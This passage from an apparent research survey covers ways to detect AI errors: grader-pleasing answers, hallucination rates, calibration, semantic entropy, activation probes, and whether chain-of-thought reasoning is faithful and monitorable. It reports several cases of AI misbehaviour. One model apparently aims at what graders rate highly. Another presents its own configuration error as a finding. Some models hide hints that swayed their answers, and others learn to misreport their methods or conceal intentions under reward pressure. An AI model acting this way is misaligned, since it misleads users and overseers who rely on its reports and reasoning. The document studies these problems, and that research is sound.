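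The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz thinks this has already affected a leading product. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he writes that GPT-6.2 Astra seems very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may differ from what the user wanted. This is one writer's impression, and the same model had the lowest cheating rate in Gray Swan's tests. Both could be right, because a model can produce answers that a grader rates highly without breaking any rule that a cheating test checks.

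### Tasks without a clear standard

AI models are well suited to grading contest proofs because experts mostly agree on whether a proof is valid. Some safety research has a similarly clear standard. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that AI agents had reduced ten measurable failures, such as deception, in small models. Public benchmarks exist for many of these failures, so the agents could check whether a fix had worked. Benchmarks like these can't be used to judge which research project is worth starting.

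*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can make that choice. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote proposals for AI safety research, and four experienced researchers scored each group of proposals from 1 to 5. They first worked alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Estimated agreement between researchers was 53% before the discussion, and 68% afterwards for judgements they were strongly confident about. The benchmark keeps only the 92 pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points, and estimated agreement on those pairs was 77%.

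The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of the pairs. Guessing would give 50%, and with so few pairs the margin of error is about ten percentage points, so this result is only weak evidence of skill. Nearly all the other models also scored within the range that chance could explain. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, scored near chance, although both were among the best models on general tests of AI agents.

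Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different research questions. If those pairs are part of the 92, it was right on only about four of the other 18, whose proposals answered the same question. The errors on those pairs may have a specific cause. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that when two proposals answer the same question, models give too much weight to how closely each one answers it. A model that does this would prefer a dull proposal that sticks to the question to a promising one that strays from it. Better instructions might fix this.

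The human figure is also uncertain. *TASTE* calculates it from one randomly drawn score per proposal, so the two scores in a pair often come from different people. The figure is 83% for the 50 pairs in which another researcher had scored both proposals. A reader commenting on *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong estimated that the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and noted that Fable 5 used little computation and had no web search. Both the researchers and Fable 5 might do better with more time. Agreement with experts also doesn't show that a judgment is correct, because nobody has carried out the projects to see which ones succeed.

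Epoch's tasks were less abstract, but the models showed a similar weakness. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that the October study gave six models 11 tasks, and that the models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on work that needed judgement. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output length limit too low for the models it was testing, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported those failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. A grader that read only the final report, without the settings, would have been unlikely to notice the mistake.

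By November, Epoch was testing six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Hong reports that none of them met the standard for employees on any task. Human graders gave Fable 5.2 an average of 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results. Epoch does now partly automate basic chart-making in its own work. It dropped that task from the October study because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart on the first try.

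## Detecting errors from a model's confidence and internal activity

A grader model is usually given only the finished text. The model that wrote the text can provide other evidence of error: whether it responds that it doesn't know, how much confidence it reports, whether it gives the same answer when asked again, and its internal activity as it writes. Anyone who can use the model can collect the first three. Reading its internal activity requires the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, which most leading companies keep private.

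### Declining to answer

The simplest signal is an "I don't know". Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, introduced a test of how reliably models give one, with 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics. They work at Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models and publishes the results. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the current version, defines a "hallucination rate":

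wrong answers / (wrong answers + partly right answers + questions declined)

The denominator excludes questions the model answered correctly, so the rate measures how often a model guesses when it doesn't have the right answer, rather than how often its answers are wrong. According to *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, 2026), the rate in November was 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reported late-October rates of 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

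The firm also publishes a net score, which is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. With the other published figures, this is enough to work out roughly what happened to all the questions:

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Guessing rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 12% | 9% | 57% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65% | 17% | 17% | 50% |
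| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 5% | 37% | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 2% | 50% | 4% |

When Fable 5.2 can't answer a question, it guesses more often than Opus 5.5, but it gives fewer wrong answers overall because it can answer more of the questions. Argon rarely gives a wrong answer, but it doesn't give a full answer to half the questions. Which model is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. A low guessing rate is also weak evidence that a model knows a lot. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third-lowest rate on the leaderboard.

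Scores are comparable only within one version of the test. In September, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reported a rate of 15% for a model. A month later, after the firm had removed questions that had become too easy, the same model scored 4%.

### Stated confidence

A user can also ask a model how likely its answer is to be right. A model has good *calibration* if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct. It has good *discrimination*, a separate property, if its right answers get higher confidence than its wrong ones.

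The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

A model can be perfectly calibrated and have no discrimination at all. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that this happens when a model gives every answer the same confidence, equal to its overall accuracy. Suppose two models each answer 1,000 questions and get 700 right:

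- **Model A** states 70% confidence every time. Its calibration is perfect, but its AUROC is 0.5. A user who sets a minimum confidence will accept either all of its answers or none.
- **Model B** states 95% for every right answer and 90% for every wrong one. Its calibration is terrible, since it is never right when it claims 90%. But its AUROC is 1, and a user who accepts only the 95% answers will get all 700 right ones and no wrong ones.

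Model B is far more useful for finding errors, and its calibration is easy to fix. Once someone has checked a sample of its answers, they can read "95%" as certainly right and "90%" as certainly wrong. Reinterpreting Model A's confidence this way wouldn't help, because it gives the same number for right and wrong answers.

Researchers often use the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between a model's confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong). Lower scores are better, so Model A, at 0.21, beats Model B, at about 0.24, even though Model A's confidence doesn't distinguish its wrong answers from its right ones. *CALIBER* (2026) therefore reports AUROC alongside the Brier score.

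*ConfidenceBench* (2026) used the Brier score to compare 15 leading models on 200 private questions. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and newer models were not always better than older ones. Two models beat the human tester. Several did worse than a "calibrated-random" baseline despite reasonable accuracy. For example, on a four-option question, someone who guesses at random and states 25% confidence gets an average Brier score of 0.19, while a model that is right 70% of the time but always claims to be certain gets a worse score of 0.30.

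### Agreement across repeated answers

Models generate text partly by chance, so asking the same question again can produce a different answer. If the answers disagree, at least one is probably wrong. Kalai and colleagues relied on this in their safeguard, which abstains when two answers differ.

With more answers, a program needs some way to measure the disagreement. Comparing exact wording doesn't work, because "Paris" and "It's Paris" are the same answer. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, group the answers by meaning first:

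1. The model answers the question ten times.
2. A language model or a smaller tool compares the answers in pairs. Two answers go in the same group if each implies the other.
3. The program calculates how widely the answers are spread across the groups.

The last step uses entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty. If fᵢ is the share of answers in group i, then:

semantic entropy = −Σ fᵢ log₂ fᵢ

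One of the paper's questions asks which European country has fado as its national music. Suppose nine of ten answers name Portugal, in various wordings, and one names Spain. Another question asks what the STARD10 protein does, and the paper shows Llama 2 describing four different functions. Suppose its ten answers split four, three, two and one:

| Question | Answers in each group | Calculation | Semantic entropy |
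|---|---|---|---|
| Fado | 9, 1 | 0.14 + 0.33 | 0.47 |
| STARD10 | 4, 3, 2, 1 | 0.53 + 0.52 + 0.46 + 0.33 | 1.85 |

A program that rejects answers scoring above 1 would accept "Portugal" and reject the model's answer about STARD10. If all ten answers to each question were worded differently, entropy calculated from exact wordings would be 3.32 for both questions, and the program could not tell them apart.

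This version only counts answers, so it works on any model. Farquhar and colleagues' standard version also uses the probability the model assigned to each answer, and the two performed about equally well. Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, semantic entropy averaged an AUROC of 0.790 at detecting wrong answers, compared with 0.691 for entropy without the grouping.

The tool can group answers incorrectly. The researchers asked a model when the broadcaster BSkyB had launched its digital service, and some answers gave only 1998 while others gave 1 October 1998. The tool treated these as different meanings, so a correct answer looked like a guess. A question with several right answers, such as "Name a Tudor monarch", would cause the same problem. Longer texts need extra work because a model may cover different facts each time. For biographies, the researchers split the text into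 claims, wrote questions that each claim would answer, and had the model answer each question several times.

### Mistakes that every sample repeats

Suppose a model's training data repeats a popular myth, and the model gives that myth as its answer all ten times it is asked. All ten answers fall into one group, so the semantic entropy is −1 × log₂ 1 = 0. A fact the model has learned perfectly also scores 0, so no threshold can separate the myth from the fact, however many answers the program collects.

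*Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) defines a *self-consistent error* as a wrong answer that the model gives by default and repeats, with the same meaning, in all 15 further samples. If a fifth of a model's wrong answers are self-consistent errors, any check based on agreement will accept at least that fifth, unless it also rejects every right answer that the model gives consistently.

Farquhar and colleagues say their method doesn't catch such errors. They designed it for what they call confabulations, which are answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. Its good results suggest that confabulations made up a large part of the errors of the models they tested. Those models included Llama 2 and GPT-4, so the proportion may be different today.

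### Probes

As a model processes each token, every layer of its network produces a list of numbers, called *activations*. A *probe* is a small classifier that takes these numbers as input and estimates whether the text is wrong. The simplest kind multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results, and converts the total to a score between 0 and 1. To set the weights, researchers need many examples of text already labelled right or wrong.

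In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained probes to spot invented names, dates, citations and similar details. They had Llama models write long answers to thousands of factual prompts. Claude 4 Sonnet then searched the web for each detail and labelled it as supported or not. The probe scores every token as the model writes it. Each detail gets the highest score among its tokens, because the mistake may be in only part of the detail, such as the last two digits of "born in 2002".

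On Llama 3.3 70B, the simple probe had an AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.71 for a version of semantic entropy adapted to long texts. A stronger probe, which also adds a small set of trained weights to the model, reached 0.90. These weights can change what the model writes, but the researchers found a way to keep the change very small.

When both methods were set to wrongly flag 10% of genuine details, the stronger probe caught 72% of the invented ones and semantic entropy caught 39%. In the acceptance formula, the probe's a is 0.90 and its b is 0.28, so the odds that a detail is genuine rise by a factor of about 3.2 if the probe doesn't flag it. For semantic entropy, the factor is only 1.5.

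These figures depend on Claude's labels, which are imperfect. When the researchers planted 904 errors in passages from Wikipedia, the labelling procedure found 81% of them and wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged details. The probes are meant to detect invented things, so they may miss a false connection between real ones. For example, they might miss the error in a biography that called Mary I the daughter of Anne Boleyn, because both women were real.

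Obeso and colleagues also tried stopping Llama 3.3 70B and returning "I don't know" whenever the probe's score got too high. On SimpleQA, the model normally attempted about 80% of the questions and got fewer than 30% of those right. Stopping it made the remaining answers more reliable, but a worthwhile reduction in errors meant losing about half of the correct answers. The researchers conclude that the probes are not yet good enough for practical use.

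### Do probes work on unfamiliar questions?

A probe may learn signs of error that appear only in its training examples, but Obeso's results are encouraging. The simple probe for Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.87 on medical questions it had not seen in training and 0.86 on mathematics problems, although it was not trained on mathematical mistakes.

Most later work is less encouraging. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) found that probes did well on the kind of data they were trained on and largely failed on other kinds. *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026) trained probes on two sets of questions and tested them on a third, and neither its new design nor a standard probe transferred reliably. In *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (2026), more complex probes trained only on trivia questions scored 0.68 to 0.74 on one new set and 0.57 to 0.68 on another.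 The paper presents this as progress because these probes beat a conventional design in five of six comparisons, but the lowest score is close to chance.

The training data probably explains part of the difference. Obeso and colleagues trained on about 25,000 answers, most of them long, on many subjects. When they trained probes only on short trivia answers, the AUROC on long texts was about 0.10 lower. The labels may matter too. "A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness" found that probes for long texts seem to transfer much better when a language model supplies the labels for both training and testing, as Claude did for Obeso's long answers. The mathematics result is harder to explain this way.

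A probe on one model can also detect errors in text written by another. When Obeso and colleagues gave one model's text to a second model with its own probe, the AUROC usually fell by only 0.02 to 0.04. *Grounding Probes* (2026) builds on this by using an open "observer" model to check text from models whose activations are private. Because the observer didn't write the text, its activations can't show whether the writing model was guessing. The probe must be detecting something about the text itself, or about how well the text fits what the observer learned in training. If it relies on that fit, it will tend to miss errors that the observer shares.

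An overall score can also overstate how well a probe detects errors. On a collection of AI answers covering several kinds of task, the "Grounding Probes" detector scored 0.894 when the researchers pooled all the answers, but averaged 0.859 when they scored each task separately. Some tasks produce more errors than others, so the pooled score partly reflects the probe's ability to recognise the type of task.

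### Tracing an error through the computation

Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, looked for reasoning errors in the way activations influence one another. They studied Llama 3.1 8B as it solved problems step by step, in four stages:

1. **Replace parts of the model.** They swapped one component in each layer for a *transcoder*, which does approximately the same calculation using a small number of active features. Researchers can often work out what a feature responds to, such as multiplication.
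2. **Draw a graph.** For each reasoning step, a program works backwards from the output and records which features and input tokens influenced it, and how strongly.
3. **Describe the graph in numbers.** These include how many features are active, how densely they connect, and how uncertain the output is.
4. **Train a classifier.** It learns from labelled steps to predict whether a new step is correct.

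The researchers tested this on arithmetic, on true-or-false logic expressions, and on GSM8K, a set of school word problems. The table gives the AUROC for each:

| Test | Best rival method | Trained on the same task | Trained on one other task, best case | Trained on all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.70 | 0.91 |
| Logic | 0.59 | 0.76 | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| Word problems | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.57 | 0.71 |

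The graphs contain information about errors that simpler methods miss. Ordinary probes scored only 0.53 to 0.56 on these steps. But the classifier transferred poorly between tasks. Training it on arithmetic errors helped little with word problems that use arithmetic, so a developer would need labelled examples of every kind of task.

A good AUROC can also be of little practical help when errors in single steps are very rare. Only 0.2% of the logic steps were wrong, and to catch 95% of those, the classifier had to flag 79% of the correct steps as well. Out of 100,000 steps, it would flag about 79,200, of which only 190 would be wrong.

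The method's main advantage is that it can sometimes show how an error arose. Given 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7), the model correctly added 5 and 9 to get 14, then multiplied 14 by 7 when it should have added 7 first. The classifier flagged that step, and the graph showed an unusually active feature associated with multiplication. When the researchers set that feature to zero and reran the step, the model calculated 14 + 7 = 21 and reached the right answer, 147. They corrected another error by strengthening an underactive feature. This is good evidence that such features help cause mistakes, but two corrected errors don't show how often the approach would work. Zhao and colleagues also say the method takes too much computing for everyday checking.

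*Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails* (2026) used similar graphs to study a model that answered questions from retrieved documents. For each set of questions, it compared 500 right answers with 500 wrong ones. The graphs for right answers were deep and densely connected, while those for wrong answers were shallow and sparse and depended on a few central features. This suggests that some patterns of failure may be common to many questions, although errors seldom make up half of all answers in real use, as they did in this test.

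*Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) found that a probe detected near misses more often than errors caused by gaps in the model's abilities. The problem with repeated answers is similar, since both signals are weakest when the model has no better answer available.

### A score without a reason

A confidence score, such as 60%, can help an organisation decide which outputs to send to a person for review. But it gives the reviewer nothing to examine, so they have to check the output from the beginning. A failed test, by contrast, gives a programmer an input to run again, and a bad citation gives a reader a page to open.

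Obeso's probes do a little better because they highlight the suspicious words. In one legal answer, they marked an invented detail about where an event took place. A lawyer would know which phrase to look up, but not what was wrong with it or what the right version was. The lawyer also couldn't dispute the score, because it comes from thousands of weights that have no individual meaning.

Even a perfectly calibrated confidence score only describes how often a group of answers is correct. If a model gives a hundred answers with 90% confidence each, about ten will be wrong, and the score doesn't distinguish them from the rest.

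## Whether disclosed reasoning reports what produced the answer

Written reasoning gives a reviewer steps to examine, which a confidence score can't. Those steps show how the model reached its answer only if the reasoning is *faithful*, meaning that it reports what influenced the answer. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that 244 out of 1,000 research papers using *chain-of-thought*, the usual name for reasoning that a model writes before it answers, treated it as a way of interpreting the model. Among the medical papers, the figure was 16 out of 42.

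### What readers see

Products present a model's reasoning in different forms, and the form affects what a reader can conclude from it:

- **Raw reasoning** is the text the model generates before its answer. The model reads this text back as it continues, so it can affect the answer. Open-weight models such as DeepSeek-R1, which anyone can download, show it in full.
- **A summary** is a shortened version of the raw reasoning. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic generally give customers only this for their recent models. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, note that competitors could train their own models on the raw text, and that it sometimes contains dangerous information that the answer leaves out.
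- **An explanation written afterwards** is what a user gets by asking "Why did you say that?" It comes too late to have influenced the answer. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, point out that a model generates it in the same way as any other text, with no access to the process that produced the answer.

A summary can omit parts of the raw reasoning, and sometimes there is no summary. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute found that up to 80% of Astra's reasoning summaries were missing on long simulated cyberattacks. Davies and Bearman want developers to give the raw reasoning to qualified outsiders, such as evaluators and accredited researchers, even if customers never see it.

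### Faithful, plausible and correct

Reasoning can be faithful without being plausible, and neither property makes the answer correct. The fractions from the discussion of grader models show some of the combinations:

| What the model did | What it wrote | Answer | Faithful | Plausible | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divided 16 and 64 by 16 | The same | 1/4 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Crossed out the sixes in 16/64 | The same | 1/4 | Yes | No | Yes |
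| Crossed out the sixes in 16/64 | "I divided both by 16" | 1/4 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Halved 26 and 64, but took half of 64 to be 34 | The same | 13/34 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Crossed out the sixes in 26/64 | "I divided both by 13" | 2/4 | No | Yes | No |

In the third row, the model invented its account, but the account is still a valid derivation. A reader who checks the division will correctly accept 1/4, but can't tell from the account that the same model will turn 26/64 into 2/4. So faithfulness matters more for predicting how the model will handle the next question than for checking an answer whose steps the reader can verify. It also matters when the reasoning is a judgement that nobody can check line by line.

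The fourth row shows why faithful reasoning is useful even when the answer is wrong. The error appears in the written reasoning, so a reader who halves 64 will find it.

### Planting a hint

Nobody can directly observe everything that influenced an answer, so researchers usually introduce an influence themselves and see whether the reasoning mentions it. Turpin and colleagues began this line of work in 2023. As Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, describes it, they added misleading cues to prompts, such as an answer attributed to an authority. The cues changed the models' answers, but the written reasoning did not mention them. The usual version of the test now has four steps:

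1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer, say B.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to another option, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is A.
3. Keep the case only if the model switches to A.
4. Read the reasoning, and count it as faithful if it acknowledges the hint.

Young tested 12 open-weight models on 498 questions, using six kinds of hint from an earlier study by Chen and colleagues. Each model answered each question once without a hint and once with each kind of hint, for a total of 41,832 runs. The hint changed the answer in 10,276 runs, about 29% of those that included one.

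The reasoning acknowledged the hint in 39.7% of these cases for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash, the lowest rate, and 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, the highest. A model's family and training method predicted its rate better than its size did. Models acknowledged only 35.5% of hints that presented an option as their own earlier answer, compared with 53.9% of hints that appealed to someone's opinion.

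A keyword search found signs of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. Young suggests that models recognise the hint's influence and systematically suppress it in their answers. A more mundane explanation is that answers are short and leave out most of the reasoning. In either case, someone who reads only the answer will usually not learn about the hint.

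These rates depend partly on the classifier used to measure them. In a second paper, Young (2026) applied three automatic classifiers to the same 10,276 reasoning texts and got overall faithfulness rates that differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. For hints that appealed to an opinion, agreement between classifiers was barely better than chance in one comparison. A ten-point gap between two studies may therefore reflect only different definitions of acknowledging a hint.

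*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that the test overstates unfaithfulness. One possible reason is that a model may change its answer independently of the hint, for instance by solving the problem on the second attempt. Another comes from *Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning*, which suggests that sentences in a model's reasoning mostly serve a purpose, and that mentioning the hint often serves none. On this view, the hint tips several close judgements during the reasoning, rather than leading the model to pick A first and then invent a justification, so the written steps did influence the answer but don't fully explain it.

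That seems a fair defence of the steps, but it helps the reader less, because someone who doesn't know about the professor can't allow for the professor's influence.

A model's measured faithfulness can depend heavily on the type of hint. Young cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers on 445 logic puzzles, in which DeepSeek-R1 reported 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. A single faithfulness rate therefore means little without a description of the hints.

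*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) also found unfaithful reasoning, by looking for contradictory answers to ordinary questions with nothing planted in them. Suppose a model answers yes when asked whether one river is longer than another, and yes again when the rivers are swapped. If it gives a different tidy argument each time, something other than those arguments probably produced both answers, perhaps a general tendency to say yes. Models trained to reason at length were generally more faithful, but not entirely so.

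### Editing the reasoning

A second test edits the model's reasoning and checks whether the answer changes. The right answer to the problem 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7) from the previous section is 147. A researcher changes "5 + 9 = 14" in the model's reasoning to "5 + 9 = 15" and lets the model continue. If the model relies on what is written, it should now answer 154. If it still answers 147, either the written step made no difference or the model corrected the mistake without writing the correction down.

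Lanham and colleagues developed this approach on Claude models in 2023, cutting the reasoning short, inserting errors and rewording it. Young reports that the answers depended on the reasoning text substantially more in some tasks than in others. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) notes that models could reach the correct answer even from reasoning that was incomplete or contained planted errors.

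Cutting the reasoning short can also show when the model settled on its answer. If the model gives the same answer after a quarter of the reasoning as after all of it, the rest probably contributed little. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites work by Boppana and colleagues in which models kept writing long after they had settled on an answer. A reader would have no obvious way to tell those later steps from the ones that affected the answer.

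If rewording the disclosed reasoning keeps its meaning but makes the model get more answers wrong, the model must have been using a feature of the exact wording that an ordinary reader would miss. OpenAI reports no evidence that GPT-6 Astra hides reasoning in this way.

Davies and Bearman argue that developers should publish results from all of these tests because each detects a different fault. Adding hints exposes justifications made up after the fact, editing the text shows whether the answer depends on it, and rewording it checks for hidden codes. Their audit of disclosures up to mid-October 2026 found that no leading developer reported a full set of results. OpenAI and Anthropic publish faithfulness results but measure them differently, and Google DeepMind does not report them systematically in its safety reports.

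### Predicting the model's next answer

People often want an explanation to help them predict what a model will do in a similar case. Suppose a model labels an email as fraudulent and gives a misspelled company name in the link as the reason. Someone who believes this will expect the label to change if the spelling is corrected. If the label stays the same, the explanation has misled them.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) turns this into a measurement. A second model, the predictor, sees the original question, the first model's answer and an altered question, and has to predict the first model's new answer. It does this with and without the explanation, and the difference is the explanation's value:

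simulatability gain = accuracy with explanation − accuracy without explanation

The study found that models' explanations help predictors. Davies and Bearman say it covered 18 leading models and see it as a possible way to compare developers. This improvement in prediction shows that the explanations contain information about the model's behaviour, but they may still be incomplete. An explanation could mention one influence accurately and omit three others.

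*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) tests whether models can predict what would change their own answers. The researchers ask a model to edit a text so that its answer would change, then run the edited text through the model to see whether it does. Larger models succeeded more often, by about 12 percentage points for each doubling in size, after controlling for dataset, model family and prompt.

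This is encouraging, but the larger models' edits also matched human explanations more closely. If most people and most models would judge a film review by the word "dull", a model can predict that replacing "dull" will change its verdict without using any information specific to itself. The test would be more convincing on cases where the model behaves differently from most people and other models.

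Herrewijnen and colleagues doubt that tests based on altered inputs suit language models. The same model can answer the same prompt differently on another run, and deleting a comma can change its answer. A model may also ignore the input and answer from memory, so its answer can stay the same after researchers remove the words it cited. These are good reasons to distrust a single changed answer, but weaker reasons to distrust an average over many runs, especially if researchers also measure how often irrelevant edits change the answer.

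### Reasoning as working memory

The tests leave a puzzle. Writing out reasoning makes models more accurate, so the text must be doing something, yet it often fails to report what influenced the answer. Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, explain this by treating the text as the model's working memory. Their description of how a model writes is short:

Sₖ₊₁ = Sₖ ⊕ M(Sₖ)

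Here Sₖ is the question plus everything the model has written so far, M is one pass through the model, and ⊕ means adding the new token to the end. Each pass can do only a limited amount of computation, and only the token carries over to the next pass. Levy and colleagues compare this to a person who is solving a problem on a whiteboard, loses their memory every ten seconds, and can add one word each time. The person would write whatever they needed to continue, which might be very different from what they would write to explain the solution to a visitor.

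Their main example uses the Catalan numbers, a sequence that turns up in counting problems and begins 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42. A program can calculate each number from the earlier ones. To get 42, it multiplies the first five numbers in pairs, working inwards from both ends, and adds the results:

(1 × 14) + (1 × 5) + (2 × 2) + (5 × 1) + (14 × 1) = 42

The program needs the numbers 1, 1, 2, 5 and 14, but they don't show which method it uses. Another program could use a different formula for the same sequence, multiplying 14 by 18/6 to get 42, and its written record would be identical. So a list of correct intermediate results can leave out the computation that connects them.

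A reader may also misunderstand how the model uses the text. Levy and colleagues imagine a program that adds 10 to every number before writing it down and subtracts 10 when reading it back. It would record 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42 as 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52. Every entry looks wrong, but the program works correctly. Similarly, a sentence such as "I need to reconsider this approach" might have a function in the model unrelated to its ordinary meaning.

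If changing a step changes the answer, the editing test shows that the model was using that step, but not that it was using it in the sense a reader would. Levy and colleagues also cite experiments in which models trained to write irrelevant reasoning still gave accurate answers.

The argument shows only that a model's working memory can be unreadable, not that it usually is. Language models learned from text in which "14" means fourteen, and nothing in ordinary training obviously rewards them for giving words or numbers different meanings. Experiments are therefore needed to determine how far the written reasoning can be trusted.

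### When the steps have to be written down

If a task is too hard for a model to do in a single pass, the model has to write its intermediate results in the text. METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) tested whether a reader can find them there. METR suspected that earlier hint experiments had found so much unfaithful reasoning partly because their hints were trivial. A model can use a hint like "the answer is A" without writing anything.

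METR chose mathematics problems with whole-number answers that a model had got wrong in ten out of ten attempts, then gave the model those problems with a clue to each answer. A correct answer therefore almost certainly meant that the model had used the clue. The 131 clues ranged from simple to complex. One gave the answer as the number of characters in a Latin phrase plus 4,002. METR also measured how well each model could work out each clue without written reasoning.

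METR examined 21,272 runs with clues that the models could not use without writing out their steps. It found only three in which a model plausibly neither showed its steps nor mentioned the clue, and even those may have been labelling errors. This is strong evidence that these models were not using a private code, because another model, OpenAI's o3, could follow the steps in plain English.

METR used a relaxed definition of faithfulness, under which the reasoning only had to show every major step. In one of its illustrations, the clue is "answer is 7 + 8 * 2", and the model claims to have dreamed that it should multiply 8 by 2, then adds 7 and answers 23. This counts as faithful because the reasoning shows the whole calculation, even though it gives a false account of where the calculation came from. When METR required the reasoning to acknowledge the clue, models were not reliably faithful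 even on complex clues.

The near-perfect result also depended on an unusual prompt. Without it, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ignored many of the clues more than 85% of the time, so METR wrote instructions that made models use them. METR acknowledges that these instructions may also have led models to mention the clues more often.

Unfaithful reasoning can still help reveal whether a model used a clue. METR gave o3 each problem without the clue, along with the model's reasoning and answer, and asked it to judge whether the model had solved the problem honestly. o3 caught 99.3% of the runs that used a clue and wrongly flagged 3.8% of those that didn't. The behaviour of interest may be much rarer in practice. If one run in a hundred used a clue, only about a fifth of the flagged runs would be genuine cases, but there would still be far fewer runs to check.

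OpenAI has measured something similar on a wider range of tasks. *Monitoring Monitorability*, by Guan, Wang and colleagues, tests whether a second model can tell from the first model's reasoning whether a hint changed the answer, which steps the first model took on a problem with few possible solutions, or whether the output has some property, such as containing a cheat. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that monitoring the reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring only actions and final outputs.

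### Newer models write less down

The necessity argument covers only problems that a model can't solve without writing out its reasoning, and that set is shrinking quickly. The UK AI Security Institute measured, in minutes, the difficulty of competition mathematics problems that models can solve half the time without writing any reasoning. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 3.6 minutes and GPT-6 Astra reached 30.9. The institute warns that some of the problems may have been in Astra's training data, which would inflate its score.

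OpenAI found that Astra tends to write shorter and less informative reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol, and more often writes almost nothing, so its reasoning gives a second model less information. Most of the difference disappears when Astra reasons at greater length.

Disclosed reasoning still sometimes omits what influenced the answer, as in the old hint experiments. One test adds a patient's opinion to health questions. The opinion shifted Astra's answers, but its reasoning presented what looked like an independent medical rationale. Yet Astra's final answers cited the opinion more often than Sol's did. A patient reading only the answers would therefore have found Astra more open than Sol, although a researcher reading only the reasoning would have found it less open.

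Other developers report mixed results. Davies and Bearman quote Google DeepMind's assessment that Gemini 4 Argon is harder to monitor than earlier models, although its reasoning remains "legible, informative, and free of spontaneous obfuscation". Anthropic still finds unfaithful reasoning in its audits, but less in its more powerful models. These results come mostly from the companies' own tests, and each company uses different ones.

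The working-memory and necessity arguments are compatible, and together they explain most of these results. A model doing a long calculation writes out intermediate results because it needs them to continue, but a patient's opinion or a professor's suggestion can influence every step without being mentioned. Disclosed reasoning is therefore most reliable about how the model worked through a hard problem and least reliable about biases, which are often what the reader most wants to know.

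### Rewarding reasoning that looks good

Rewarding models for good reasoning does not necessarily solve the problem, because it can teach them to misreport their methods. Suppose a training program gives one point for a right answer and another for reasoning that a grader finds sound. A model that simplifies 16/64 to 1/4 by crossing out the sixes gets one point if it reports doing so, and two if it claims to have divided both numbers by 16. The method is equally bad in both cases, so the second point rewards the model only for misreporting it.

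If the program had rewarded only the answer, the false account would have received no extra reward. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that models trained on step-by-step scores can write steps that look like serious mathematics but do none of the required work.

Davies and Bearman note that penalising particular content in the reasoning can lead a model to hide an intention instead of changing its behaviour. A developer who sees fewer alarming passages after such training can't tell which has happened.

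Developers can avoid some of this by grading only the final answer or proof, not the reasoning before it. But they then lose the feedback on individual steps that helped graders in "Let's Verify Step by Step". Grading only the answer also doesn't encourage the model to mention everything that influenced it, since omitting a hint doesn't lower its grade.

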